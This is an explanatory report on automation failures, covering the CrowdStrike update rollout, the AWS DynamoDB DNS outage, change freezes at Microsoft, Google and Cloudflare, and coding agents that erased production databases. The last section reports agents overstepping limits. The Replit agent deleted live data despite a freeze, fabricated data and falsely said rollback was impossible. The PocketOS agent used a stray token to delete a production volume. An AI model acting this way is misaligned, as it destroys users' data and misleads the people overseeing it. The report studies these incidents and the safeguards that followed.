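The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* criticized the company for relying on a validator instead of testing how updates behaved on real machines. The criticism is fair because CrowdStrike already tested its software and released it in stages. Meyers told Congress that the company now treated content updates as code. According to The Record, he added that he didn't believe this was yet an industry standard.

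### What customers can now delay

Meyers described the new system to Congress as a set of concentric rings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CrowdStrike first tests updates internally, then sends them to customers who have volunteered for early access, and then makes them generally available. Customers can wait longer or refuse the updates, and CrowdStrike can't override their choice.

CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a technical reference for administrators, describes the current controls. It divides content into four categories. For each, an administrator can choose early access or general release, and can delay general release by 1 to 72 hours. Administrators can pause three of the categories indefinitely. They cannot pause the one for system-critical content, but they can keep any category at a fixed version, which has much the same effect. They can also apply different policies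 to different groups of machines, such as early access for test computers and a two-day delay for hospital servers.

At 10 to 12 updates a day, a machine with a 24-hour delay could be up to 12 updates behind, and one with a 72-hour delay up to 36. A delay also protects customers only if enough varied organizations agree to install updates before everyone else. If every customer waited 72 hours, they would all receive a faulty update at the same time, and CrowdStrike could detect the fault beforehand only through its internal tests.

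### The case for speed and the case for delay

In his written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers argued that attackers were stealing data or causing damage sooner and sooner after breaking in. He also compared CrowdStrike's customers to a population with community immunity. When the company sees a new attack on one customer, it can update every other sensor to recognize it. A customer who delays updates stays exposed longer to attacks that CrowdStrike can already detect.

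Tomer Weingarten, who runs the rival company SentinelOne, argued shortly after the outage that security products should rely on a more resilient system on the device instead of constant updates. The subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, told Meyers that other vendors considered CrowdStrike's pace unsafe and contrary to industry standards. Meyers replied that he knew of no standard for how often to update, and that CrowdStrike would keep sending updates as often as it needed to.

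Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. Weingarten's proposal would also involve a different trade-off, since a product that receives fewer updates must detect new attacks using the information it already has. But how many updates to send is partly separate from how to release them, because CrowdStrike can send 12 updates a day and still release each one in stages.

Releasing updates in stages is worthwhile, roughly, if *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that an update causes a disaster, *L* is the loss that stages would prevent, and *c* is the extra loss from attacks while customers wait. At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike releases about 4,000 a year, or 40,000 in a decade. Meyers said the company had gone a decade without a similar incident, so 1 in 40,000 is a plausible value for *q*. With Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for *L*, *q* × *L* is about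 $135,000 per update.

This figure is very uncertain. It is based on a single disaster and the assumption that CrowdStrike always sent updates at its 2024 pace, and it leaves out losses beyond the Fortune 500. But it shows why the same delay shouldn't apply to every update. Waiting two hours for a routine update probably costs customers less than $135,000 in extra attacks, but waiting could cost far more if an attack is already spreading. The right delay also depends on the machine. Both a crash and a successful attack may do more harm on a hospital server than on an office laptop, so administrators have to weigh both risks.

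The argument for releasing updates quickly has grown stronger since 2024. At a CrowdStrike conference in November 2026, chief executive George Kurtz said that AI agents were putting advanced attack methods within reach of many more people (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). CrowdStrike counted 972 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly security fixes in September 2026 and 1,413 in October. Detection updates can help protect computers from attacks on such flaws until their owners install the fixes. However, a fault in a security product would do just as much damage as in 2024, so faster attacks justify shortening the rollout stages but not removing them.

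### Microsoft's new rules and the move out of the kernel

CrowdStrike's changes applied only to its products, but many other security vendors also ran software in the Windows kernel. Microsoft met with vendors and government officials in September 2024 and later that year started the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a program to prevent similar outages and speed up recovery.

Microsoft imposed its new requirements through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a program that helps security vendors integrate their products with Windows. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains that members must release updates gradually, in rings, monitor the effects, and test their incident response procedures. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards. The program has roughly 100 members, according to Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive. The gradual releases that CrowdStrike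 adopted after its own failure thus became a requirement for much of the industry.

Microsoft has also built the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets vendors run their security products in user mode, where ordinary apps run, instead of in the kernel. Windows passes each product the information it needs. A crash in a product running in user mode would be much less likely to stop the computer.

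Geller's article, published in March 2026, describes why the move out of the kernel was slow. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows design expert, explained that a kernel program could inspect a new process and stop it before it did anything, while a user-mode program learned about the process only afterward, which might be too late if the process did its damage quickly. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that malware running at the same level as a security product has an equal chance to disable it. User-mode software is also slower at some tasks, and Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET worried that customers would turn features off if their computers slowed down. Vendors also had to go through decades of code to list every feature they needed to preserve. Anscombe expected some security software to stay in the kernel.

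Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products can use it to monitor files, processes and system settings, and to block suspicious events. This partly answers Yosifovich's objection about timing. Windows can also restore a computer if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, the problem that left so many machines stuck in 2024.

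Few products use the platform yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their first versions by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Most of the other vendors on Microsoft's list, including SentinelOne, gave dates in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike expects the platform to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests that Falcon will keep a kernel component. Microsoft has changed how vendors must release updates, but more than two years after the outage it has only begun to move their software out of the kernel.

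Microsoft has also automated part of the recovery, which technicians did by hand in 2024. If a widespread fault prevents computers from starting, a feature called quick machine recovery can connect them to Microsoft from recovery mode, download a fix and install it. The feature is on by default in the Home edition of Windows 11, but administrators must enable it in the Pro and Enterprise editions. Businesses mostly use those editions, so the feature is off by default on many of the computers most likely to run Falcon.

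### Whether CrowdStrike slowed its automation

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file but kept sending content updates. The day after the outage, it said Falcon was still checking for misuse of named pipes. Two months later it was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, and Meyers gave no sign that it would send fewer.

Updates now take longer to reach most customers because they pass through several stages and sometimes a delay the customer has chosen. But software controls more of that process than before. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a new distribution system that moves updates from one stage to the next automatically, based on measurements of machine health. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode automatically. CrowdStrike tests its products on thousands of combinations of operating systems, hardware and other software. The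 report is the company's own account and gives no figures for how many faulty updates the system has stopped.

The clearest new role for people is on the customers' side. An administrator who keeps content at a fixed version has to decide when to move to a newer one, so a person now approves a change that used to be automatic. This counts as slowing down for that customer. CrowdStrike hasn't published how many customers keep content at a fixed version, and its tools also let them automate changes to their update settings. A 24-hour delay changes the timing of updates but adds no approval for individual ones, because an administrator sets it once and software applies it to every update.

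CrowdStrike has meanwhile given software a larger role in fighting attacks. In June 2026 it appointed a Chief AI and Autonomous Systems Officer, Bartley Richardson, to work toward "more autonomous" security (CrowdStrike, 2026). At its annual conference that September it introduced SafeMind, a set of AI models and supporting software that the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch described as autonomous defense (*クラウドストライク、「Fal.Con 2026」の成果を発表*, 2026). In November it made investigations by coordinated teams of AI agents generally available. These announcements indicate the company's direction, but not how often customers let the agents block an attack or change a system without approval.

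CrowdStrike has also released tools that limit AI agents, including those that customers use for other work. EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* describes a product that finds the agents in an organization, monitors them and restricts their access. In November 2026 the company added an AI Kill Switch, which lets customers quickly cut off access to an AI model.

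## Automation switched off and on again: Amazon's DynamoDB outage of October 2025 and other pauses

When DynamoDB failed in October 2025, AWS switched off the automation behind the failure in every Region, including those that were working normally, and took up to eight days to turn it all back on. CrowdStrike, by contrast, kept its automatic updates running after its outage.

Many websites, apps and other AWS services rely on DynamoDB. Programs look up its address in DNS, under a separate name for each Region. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, DNS began returning an empty answer for the main name in Northern Virginia, the Region where S3 had failed in 2017. Programs that used that name could no longer open new connections to the database.

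### The Planner and the three Enactors

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the failure in a talk at AWS's re:Invent conference that year. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The transcript may contain errors, but AWS's *Best of re:Invent* confirms the speaker and subject, and the main times match those in AWS's written summary.

In each Region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests across servers. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. A second program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plan into effect through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors per Region, each doing the same work in a different Availability Zone, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

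To apply a plan, an Enactor creates a complete new set of DNS records, then moves a pointer from the old set to the new one. Engineers can undo a change by moving the pointer back. Old sets accumulate, so after applying a plan, the Enactor runs a clean-up that deletes the sets from much older plans.

An Enactor must also hold a lock on an address before changing it. If another Enactor has the lock, the first one waits and tries again. Howard said the updates would have been safe without locks, but that engineers found it easier to understand a system that made one change at a time.

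### How one Enactor erased the address

The failure was a race condition, a bug that appears only when programs happen to act in a particular order. The following example uses invented plan numbers.

1. Plan 10 is in use. Enactor A picks up plan 11, checks that it is newer than plan 10, and starts work.
2. Enactor A tries to lock an address, but another Enactor has the lock. It waits, tries again, and fails several more times.
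3. Meanwhile, the Planner writes plans 12 to 20, and the other two Enactors apply them. Enactor B finishes plan 20 and starts its clean-up.
4. Enactor A finally gets the lock and moves the pointer from plan 20 back to plan 11. Its check from step 1 is now out of date, but it doesn't check again.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 11 because it is much older than plan 20. The pointer now leads to nothing, so DNS has no address to return.

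DynamoDB's engineers had expected an Enactor to install a slightly old plan occasionally. This was harmless because a newer plan would soon replace it, and the clean-up did not delete recent plans. They had not foreseen that an Enactor could fall so far behind that its plan was old enough to delete.

AWS's written summary attributed this to unusually high delays, which Howard later called too vague. He said one Enactor had failed to get the lock several times in a row, whereas engineers would expect the failures to be spread evenly among the three. If each attempt failed independently with a probability of 2/3, an Enactor would fail 10 times in a row about 1.7% of the time, and 20 times in a row about once in 3,300. The real odds may be quite different, but a system that runs all day in every Region will eventually produce very unlikely sequences. Testing is much less likely to find them,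 and Howard said engineers could run a test of this code a million times without seeing the fault.

### Why the automation could not repair itself

The outage could have been short, because the Planner was still writing plans and the next one would normally have restored the address. But whenever an Enactor moved the pointer, it also updated a rollback record of the plan in use just before, which was meant to help engineers recover faster. Enactors made both changes in a single transaction, so either both succeeded or neither did. With the active plan deleted, they had no previous plan to record. Their code couldn't handle that, so the whole transaction failed for every Enactor with every new plan.

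Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post by an independent engineer, points out that AWS added each part of this system to improve reliability. For example, the extra Enactors protected against a zone failure, and the clean-up kept Route 53 from running out of room for records. Together, these individually sensible choices caused an outage that the system could not end on its own.

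Engineers therefore had to repair the records by hand. One of the hundreds of alarms the DynamoDB team received pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it. The plans had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the work further. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on a working Enactor. The engineers had to work around the system they were trying to fix, as engineers had at Facebook in 2021 and OpenAI in 2024.

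Amazon's engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM and restored the records at 2:25 AM. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 AM because their systems had stored the empty DNS answer and kept using it.

### Failures in EC2 and the load balancers

The disruption continued after AWS restored DynamoDB two and a half hours into the outage. EC2, the service that rents out servers, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. Each machine holds a lease, a time-limited record that a management program must keep renewing. The leases began to expire during the outage, and EC2 won't start a new server on a machine without a current lease. When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM its engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting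 parts of the system, and by 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

New servers then had to wait for their network settings because another program had a backlog. Load balancers started using some of these servers before the settings arrived, so health checks alternated between passing and failing. The automation took load-balancer equipment out of service after a failed check and returned it after the next successful one. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failover between zones and removed more working capacity.

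At 9:36 AM, engineers turned off the automatic failover. The healthy capacity returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM, shortly after EC2 recovered. During those four and a half hours, the load balancers ran better without the automation, though engineers would have had to respond themselves if a zone had really failed.

### Eight days without the DNS automation

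AWS kept the DNS automation off for much longer. Howard said engineers finished disabling it in all Regions at 12:38 UTC on October 20, almost six hours after the outage began. By then they knew a race condition was responsible, but not exactly how it worked. Every Region had the same system, so the same failure could have happened in any of them.

AWS had corrected the bug and validated the fix by October 22. The fix reached the first Region by October 24 and every Region by October 28, by which time the automation was running again. The pause therefore lasted at most eight days, and AWS may have restarted the automation earlier in some Regions. These dates come only from AWS, but Howard gave them in a talk that was frank about the company's mistakes.

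The system's design made such a long pause possible. If the Planner and Enactors stop while the records are correct, DNS keeps returning the same addresses. Howard called this being able to "freeze the world in place". AWS couldn't easily add DynamoDB capacity during the pause, but it normally installs capacity well in advance. A pause is much harder for a service that must respond to new conditions every minute, such as one that blocks attacks.

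AWS turned the automation back on in every Region, and Howard said the system was operating "totally normally again". He did not mention any new requirement for a person to approve plans. The pause was thus for repairs, and it was much shorter than the 90 days of extra controls that Amazon later introduced in its retail business.

### What AWS changed

AWS had promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting the DNS automation. To check the fix, its engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach. Software searches those states for any that break a rule, such as the rule that an active address must always lead to an existing plan. The method suits race conditions because the search covers rare sequences of events as thoroughly as common ones.

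The engineers wrote the model in a language called TLA+, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The model showed that DynamoDB's original design had been correct and that later code changes had introduced the bug, so a model made only at the design stage would have missed it.

A model is therefore most useful if engineers keep comparing it with the code. AWS engineers used Amazon Q for this too, and it found differences that had led to the race condition, along with others that were deliberate simplifications in the model. In an earlier search of the logs, it had pointed to an error more than half a minute after the outage began, which was an effect of the failure, not its cause. Engineers had to judge which findings mattered. After fixing the code, they ran the comparison again, and the result gave them confidence to restart the automation. According to Howard, AI helped AWS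 restore the automation sooner. Amazon sells the assistant, so he had a reason to praise it, but he also described its mistakes.

AWS planned to add velocity control to its load balancers, limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Suppose a load balancer has 12 units of capacity, four in each of three zones, and faulty checks make two zones look unhealthy. Without a limit, the automation removes eight units and leaves four to handle all the traffic. With a limit of four, eight stay in service. But if both zones really have failed, the load balancer keeps sending some traffic to broken equipment.

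AWS turned the failover back on before it had finished adding this limit, so the load balancers ran the same automation without the limit for at least a short time. AWS also planned to test EC2's lease recovery at scale and to limit incoming work when queues grow too long.

A more ambitious change would divide the DNS automation into cells, as AWS had already done with other parts of DynamoDB. In October 2025, one DNS plan still covered a whole Region. Howard said each cell would eventually get its own DNS name and its own copy of the management system, so that a similar bug would affect only part of a Region. AWS had planned this change before the outage, but it can't finish until many customers update the software they use to connect to DynamoDB.

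Howard also discussed slowing routine updates. Most new plans added capacity or shifted traffic, and these changes could take hours without causing problems. He said the race condition would never have appeared with fewer plans. AWS could therefore send routine updates through a slow, careful route and keep a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would seldom use the fast route and might discover only in a crisis that it was broken. Howard presented this as an open question.

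Surfing Complexity praised the talk but noted that its closing lessons didn't cover how to design systems that are easier to repair, even though Howard had described how alarms, identifiers and logs made the engineers' work harder.

### Change freezes at Microsoft and Google Cloud

Other operators have also stopped changes after an outage, but a change freeze differs from what AWS did. A freeze stops people and software from altering a system, while automation already running may continue.

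On October 29, 2025, an incompatible configuration spread worldwide through Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering companies' websites to users. Microsoft blocked configuration changes until November 5 while it added safeguards, and continued to work on further protections after lifting the block. One goal was for the system to restore its last working configuration automatically within about 10 minutes.

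The freeze also stopped customers from changing their own settings. On October 31, with changes still blocked, Podlawski (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum how long the freeze would last. Such a freeze is hard to maintain for long, since customers may need to launch a new site or correct a mistake.

Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025 began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google service is authorized and within the customer's limits. Google had released new code for it two weeks earlier, one Region at a time. The rollout didn't reveal the fault because nothing used the new code until June 12, when a policy change with blank fields triggered it. The policy data reached every Region within seconds, causing Service Control to crash repeatedly worldwide. CrowdStrike's fault had gone unnoticed in much the same way while the 21st field was unused.

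Google had built an off switch for the new code and finished applying it within 40 minutes. Most Regions then recovered, but one large Region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many programs restarted together that they overloaded a database. According to Google's incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the company then froze manual policy updates and all changes to Service Control until it had completely repaired the system. The report gives no end date for the freeze. The planned repairs included replicating global data gradually and requiring new features to start switched off.

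This freeze didn't make Google's operations less autonomous, because Service Control resumed checking requests automatically and the policy updates named in the freeze were manual.

Google took a stricter step after a power failure in its London Region on October 20, 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), workers had disconnected one of a data center's two main power lines for repairs when the other failed. A controller should have started the backup generators, but it detected voltage on the far side of the disconnected line and registered the building as still powered. A second controller running the same logic made the same error. The fault also blocked the on-site team from switching to another supply remotely. The batteries lasted only a few minutes, and the disruption continued for more than six hours.

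Google froze planned maintenance at similar sites and added stricter approvals for data-center configuration changes outside its standard designs. It marked both steps complete on October 30, apparently the date they took effect, and didn't say how long they would last. This is a clear case of an operator requiring more human approval after an automation failure, but the new approvals apply to equipment changes, and software still starts the generators. Google corrected the controller's logic and tested it, and the on-site team now practices restarting the generators by hand twice per shift.

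### Cloudflare's freeze and the automation that followed

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. Every few minutes, it used an automated query to create a file for its bot-detection software, then sent the file to the whole network. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query to return duplicate entries. The file grew beyond the software's limit of 200 entries, and the software that handles web traffic crashed.

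At first the network kept failing and recovering, because engineers had updated only part of the database and the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. This pattern made them suspect an attack. Cloudflare stopped creating and distributing the files automatically at 14:24 UTC, and engineers inserted an older file by hand (Cloudflare, 2025). Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The company doesn't say in its account when automatic updates resumed.

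Cloudflare had another outage on December 5. It was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the change. They turned the tool off through a different system, which sent the instruction to the whole network within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) said it was "locking down all changes to our network" until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

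Cloudflare didn't announce when the freeze ended. It had another incident on January 22, 2026, when an error in an automated routing configuration caused its Miami data center to send out incorrect routes, so at least some changes had probably resumed within seven weeks.

During the freeze, Cloudflare announced a program to prevent similar outages and gave it priority over all other work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released new software in stages, with automatic checks and rollback, but sent configuration changes everywhere at once. CrowdStrike had also left its fastest changes out of its staged releases. Cloudflare's program would extend the staged process to configuration changes.

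The program also replaced manual work with automation, and this caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to other networks. Cloudflare's staff had to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes these manual steps as risky because they were close to production, so engineers wrote software to find prefixes awaiting deletion and remove them.

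The program's request for that list left out a value, so the system it queried returned every prefix, and the program started deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it and disabled its regular runs. Full recovery took until 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the first withdrawals, partly because the program had also deleted settings that engineers had to restore.

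Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) argues that clean-up is always dangerous because people can rarely be certain that nothing still uses what they are deleting. The DynamoDB outage supports this, since a clean-up job also deleted something in use. A person removing one prefix can make the same mistake, but is unlikely to repeat it 1,100 times before anyone notices.

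Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker, which stops changes that happen too fast or affect too much. The February program withdrew an average of about 22 prefixes a minute. A breaker set to stop after 50 withdrawals, for example, would have halted it in a little over two minutes. Tuber and Trumic reported no plan to return to manual removals.

Cloudflare finished the program in the spring of 2026. Its *Code Orange* update describes Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if they cause problems. If the network receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the previous one. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the software that runs customers' programs on its network. It sends them first to customers on its free plan, who therefore take on more of the risk.

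The company also added some human review. An AI system checks all code against the company's engineering rules, and if it finds a possible violation, an additional person must review the code before release. Software still controls the rollout.

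## Coding agents that deleted production databases

In several cases in 2025 and 2026, a coding agent wrote a faulty command and erased a live database. Cloudflare's clean-up program, by contrast, withdrew customers' prefixes because of a faulty request that engineers had written. Most of those who lost databases were small companies or individuals, and their accounts are less complete than the post-mortems AWS and Cloudflare publish.

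### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. The agent writes the code, runs it and sets up the database, so a customer may never read the code. People call this vibe coding.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried Replit in July 2025 and wrote about it publicly as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) mentions his blog post from July 12. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin was complaining about lies or half-truths in an email the agent had written, but he still liked its ideas and prose.

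Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted the app's live database. When he asked, the agent confirmed this and reported wiping records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. News reports repeated the agent's figures, which may not be exact because it had also made up data during the trial.

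The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll it back. Replit (2025) had announced previews of saved checkpoints and a "time travel" feature two months earlier, and The Stack found that the company's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr's own account, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery of the data, and the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups when it gave that answer.

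### Why the freeze had no effect

At the time, an app on Replit could use the same database during development and after publication. The agent needed to write to that database because building an app involves creating tables, filling them with test data and deleting them. Once the database also held real records, any of these routine actions could destroy those records.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat. It didn't remove any of the agent's permissions, and no other software checked the agent's commands against it. By contrast, when Microsoft froze changes to Azure Front Door in October 2025, even customers couldn't change their own settings. According to SaaStr's account, Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce, and other vibe-coding services had the same problem.

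Sharing one database between development and production probably made recovery easier, because Replit's rollback covered the development environment, which in this case included the live data. With separate databases, rolling back development leaves production unchanged, so production needs its own backups.

### What Replit changed, and when

Replit launched separate development and production databases on Monday, July 21, three days after Lemkin's post, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. The feature began as a test version for new apps, and Replit planned to extend it to everyone later, according to *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, Plushcap's summary of the announcement. Plushcap's summary of another Replit post, apparently from about May, already lists the separation as a new feature. The deletion therefore probably sped up work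 that Replit had already started.

Under the current system, Replit normally creates a production database when a customer publishes an app. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a new column, reach production when the customer publishes again. The agent can read production records only through a read-only copy. That restriction would have stopped the command that deleted Lemkin's data, whatever the agent's reason for running it. It gives less protection against a faulty structural change, because publishing carries the change into production.

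Some customers found the separation between development and production databases annoying. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one asked how to return to the old setup. Others suggested connecting the published app to the development database, or asking the agent to write a script that copies development data into production. Either method gives the agent a way to damage live data again.

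The easier restore was mostly an improvement to an existing Replit feature. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes a checkpoint system that saves the whole state of a project. Replit also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and redesigned a screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart, according to its release notes for August 1, 2025. An agent that can look up the rollback instructions is less likely to say that no rollback exists, though it can still give a wrong answer.

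Replit took longer to release the planning-only mode, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, had promised shortly after the deletion so that customers could discuss ideas without risking their code. It appeared in the release notes for September 5, 2025, seven weeks after Lemkin's post. Customers could draw up a list of tasks in plan mode, then switch to build mode to carry them out.

It is unclear how firmly plan mode blocked changes. In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, another forum thread, a customer complained that the documentation did not fully guarantee that it would. By November 2026, Replit was telling customers that planning worked "without a separate mode" and that they should say explicitly if they wanted a plan without implementation. Customers who don't want the agent to make changes are therefore relying on a written request again, as Lemkin did, but the agent no longer has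 the same direct access to live data.

### More work for Replit's agents

Lemkin kept using Replit. About a week after the deletion, SFist (2025) reported that he credited the company with "mega improvements", although SaaStr still questioned in its article whether vibe coding was ready for commercial apps.

Replit then gave its agents more to do. On September 10, 2025, less than eight weeks after Lemkin's post, Replit's *Introducing Agent 3* (2025) advertised a new version as ten times more autonomous than the last. That is a marketing figure, but it shows that the company was moving toward greater autonomy. In February 2026, Replit gave the agent access to the logs of published apps, which record problems in live use.

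The largest step came in October 2026. *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a fault in a live app, writes and checks a fix, deploys it to production and then reports what it changed. A month later, Replit (2026) introduced Missions, in which a group of agents works toward a goal within a budget and limits that the customer sets. As a demonstration, the company had agents build a monitoring platform in two days for under $3,000.

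The only lasting restriction Replit placed on its agent was removing its ability to change live records directly. Replit didn't require a person to approve each change, and it later let an agent deploy software to production without human approval. Overall, Replit's agents had more autonomy 15 months after the deletion than before it.

### Other deletions in 2025

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a security company, asked it to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder. According to his account, quoted by Slashdot, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Its later move commands overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*.

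This can happen because some move commands treat a missing destination folder as a new file name. The first file takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before it, so only the last is left. Gupta lost personal files, not production data, but the cause is relevant to the database cases. The agent had permission to move the files and was doing what he had asked, but it didn't check that the folder existed.

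A person had made a comparable mistake a few weeks before the Replit deletion. Nélio Bila was adding a feature to an app with Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. Prisma warned that the live structure no longer matched its records and suggested a reset, which deletes all the data and rebuilds the tables. In *URGENT*, a plea for help on a support forum, Bila (2025) says he went ahead with the reset by mistake on June 29. He lost more than 180 research protocols and had no local backups.

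Two months later, Prisma (2025) added a guardrail that tries to detect whether Claude Code, Cursor, Replit or another coding agent is running its tool, and blocks a forced reset if so. The agent must then explain the danger and ask the user for consent. But Prisma's documentation shows that once the user agrees, the agent sets the value that unlocks the command. The tool can't independently verify the user's answer, so the guardrail depends on the agent reporting it truthfully. In a later article, Prisma concluded that such checks weren't enough and that the tool should make the catastrophic action impossible to start.

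### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a hosting company.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an agent that encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single deletion request. Crane says the deletion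 took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete storage. The volume contained live data, and its backups disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had any record of. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

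In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with most of this. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the same action.

The two accounts differ about the backups. Crane, writing a little over a day after the deletion, believed they were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the old deletion route made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data after Crane published his post, so the loss was not permanent, as he had feared, but he may have accurately described what he could see and restore at the time.

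They also disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave the token too much access. When sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that scoped keys "would be nice", apparently unaware that Railway offered them.

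Neither account makes it fully clear what a better token would have prevented. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume, but PocketOS had created this one to manage web addresses for its services, which probably required access to production. A safe token for that job would also need a limit on the actions it allows, so that it could change an address but not delete storage. The project and environment limits Abdelwahab describes don't restrict actions in this way.

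### What Railway and Cursor did next

Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that it had extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its API, so an "overeager agent" could no longer erase data with a single request. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make clearer what each token can do.

Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that no agent could complete, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's undo period instead lets the request go ahead and gives the owner time to reverse it. This suits automated systems that delete storage all day, because nobody has to approve each request or predict which ones are mistakes.

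It works only if someone notices the deletion in time. A company would notice the loss of a busy database within minutes, but it might not look at an archive for weeks. Weekends can also delay discovery. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopened.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions and short-lived tokens that the customer can limit to chosen projects. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because the fixed set restricts only what an agent does through that server. An agent on a developer's computer could still find an old token and call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

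Crane wrote too early to report any changes Cursor made after the PocketOS deletion, and Abdelwahab covers only Railway's changes. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. He also reports that in December 2025, after an agent ran commands despite a user's order to run nothing, a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in the software that enforces Cursor's planning mode.

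Railway has since widened its use of agents. Its *Changelog #0316* (November 13, 2026) introduces tasks that a script can hand to an agent running in the background. The agent pauses to ask questions only if the user selects that option. In Railway's example, the agent fixes a failing test and submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that others must accept, so colleagues can still review background work before it reaches production.

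### The same failure without a search for credentials

Agents have also deleted live data using access that people gave them or left where they could find it. In early 2026, the developer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases. While trying to remove duplicate resources it had created by mistake, the agent deleted the entire production database of Grigorev's education site, DataTalks.Club. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

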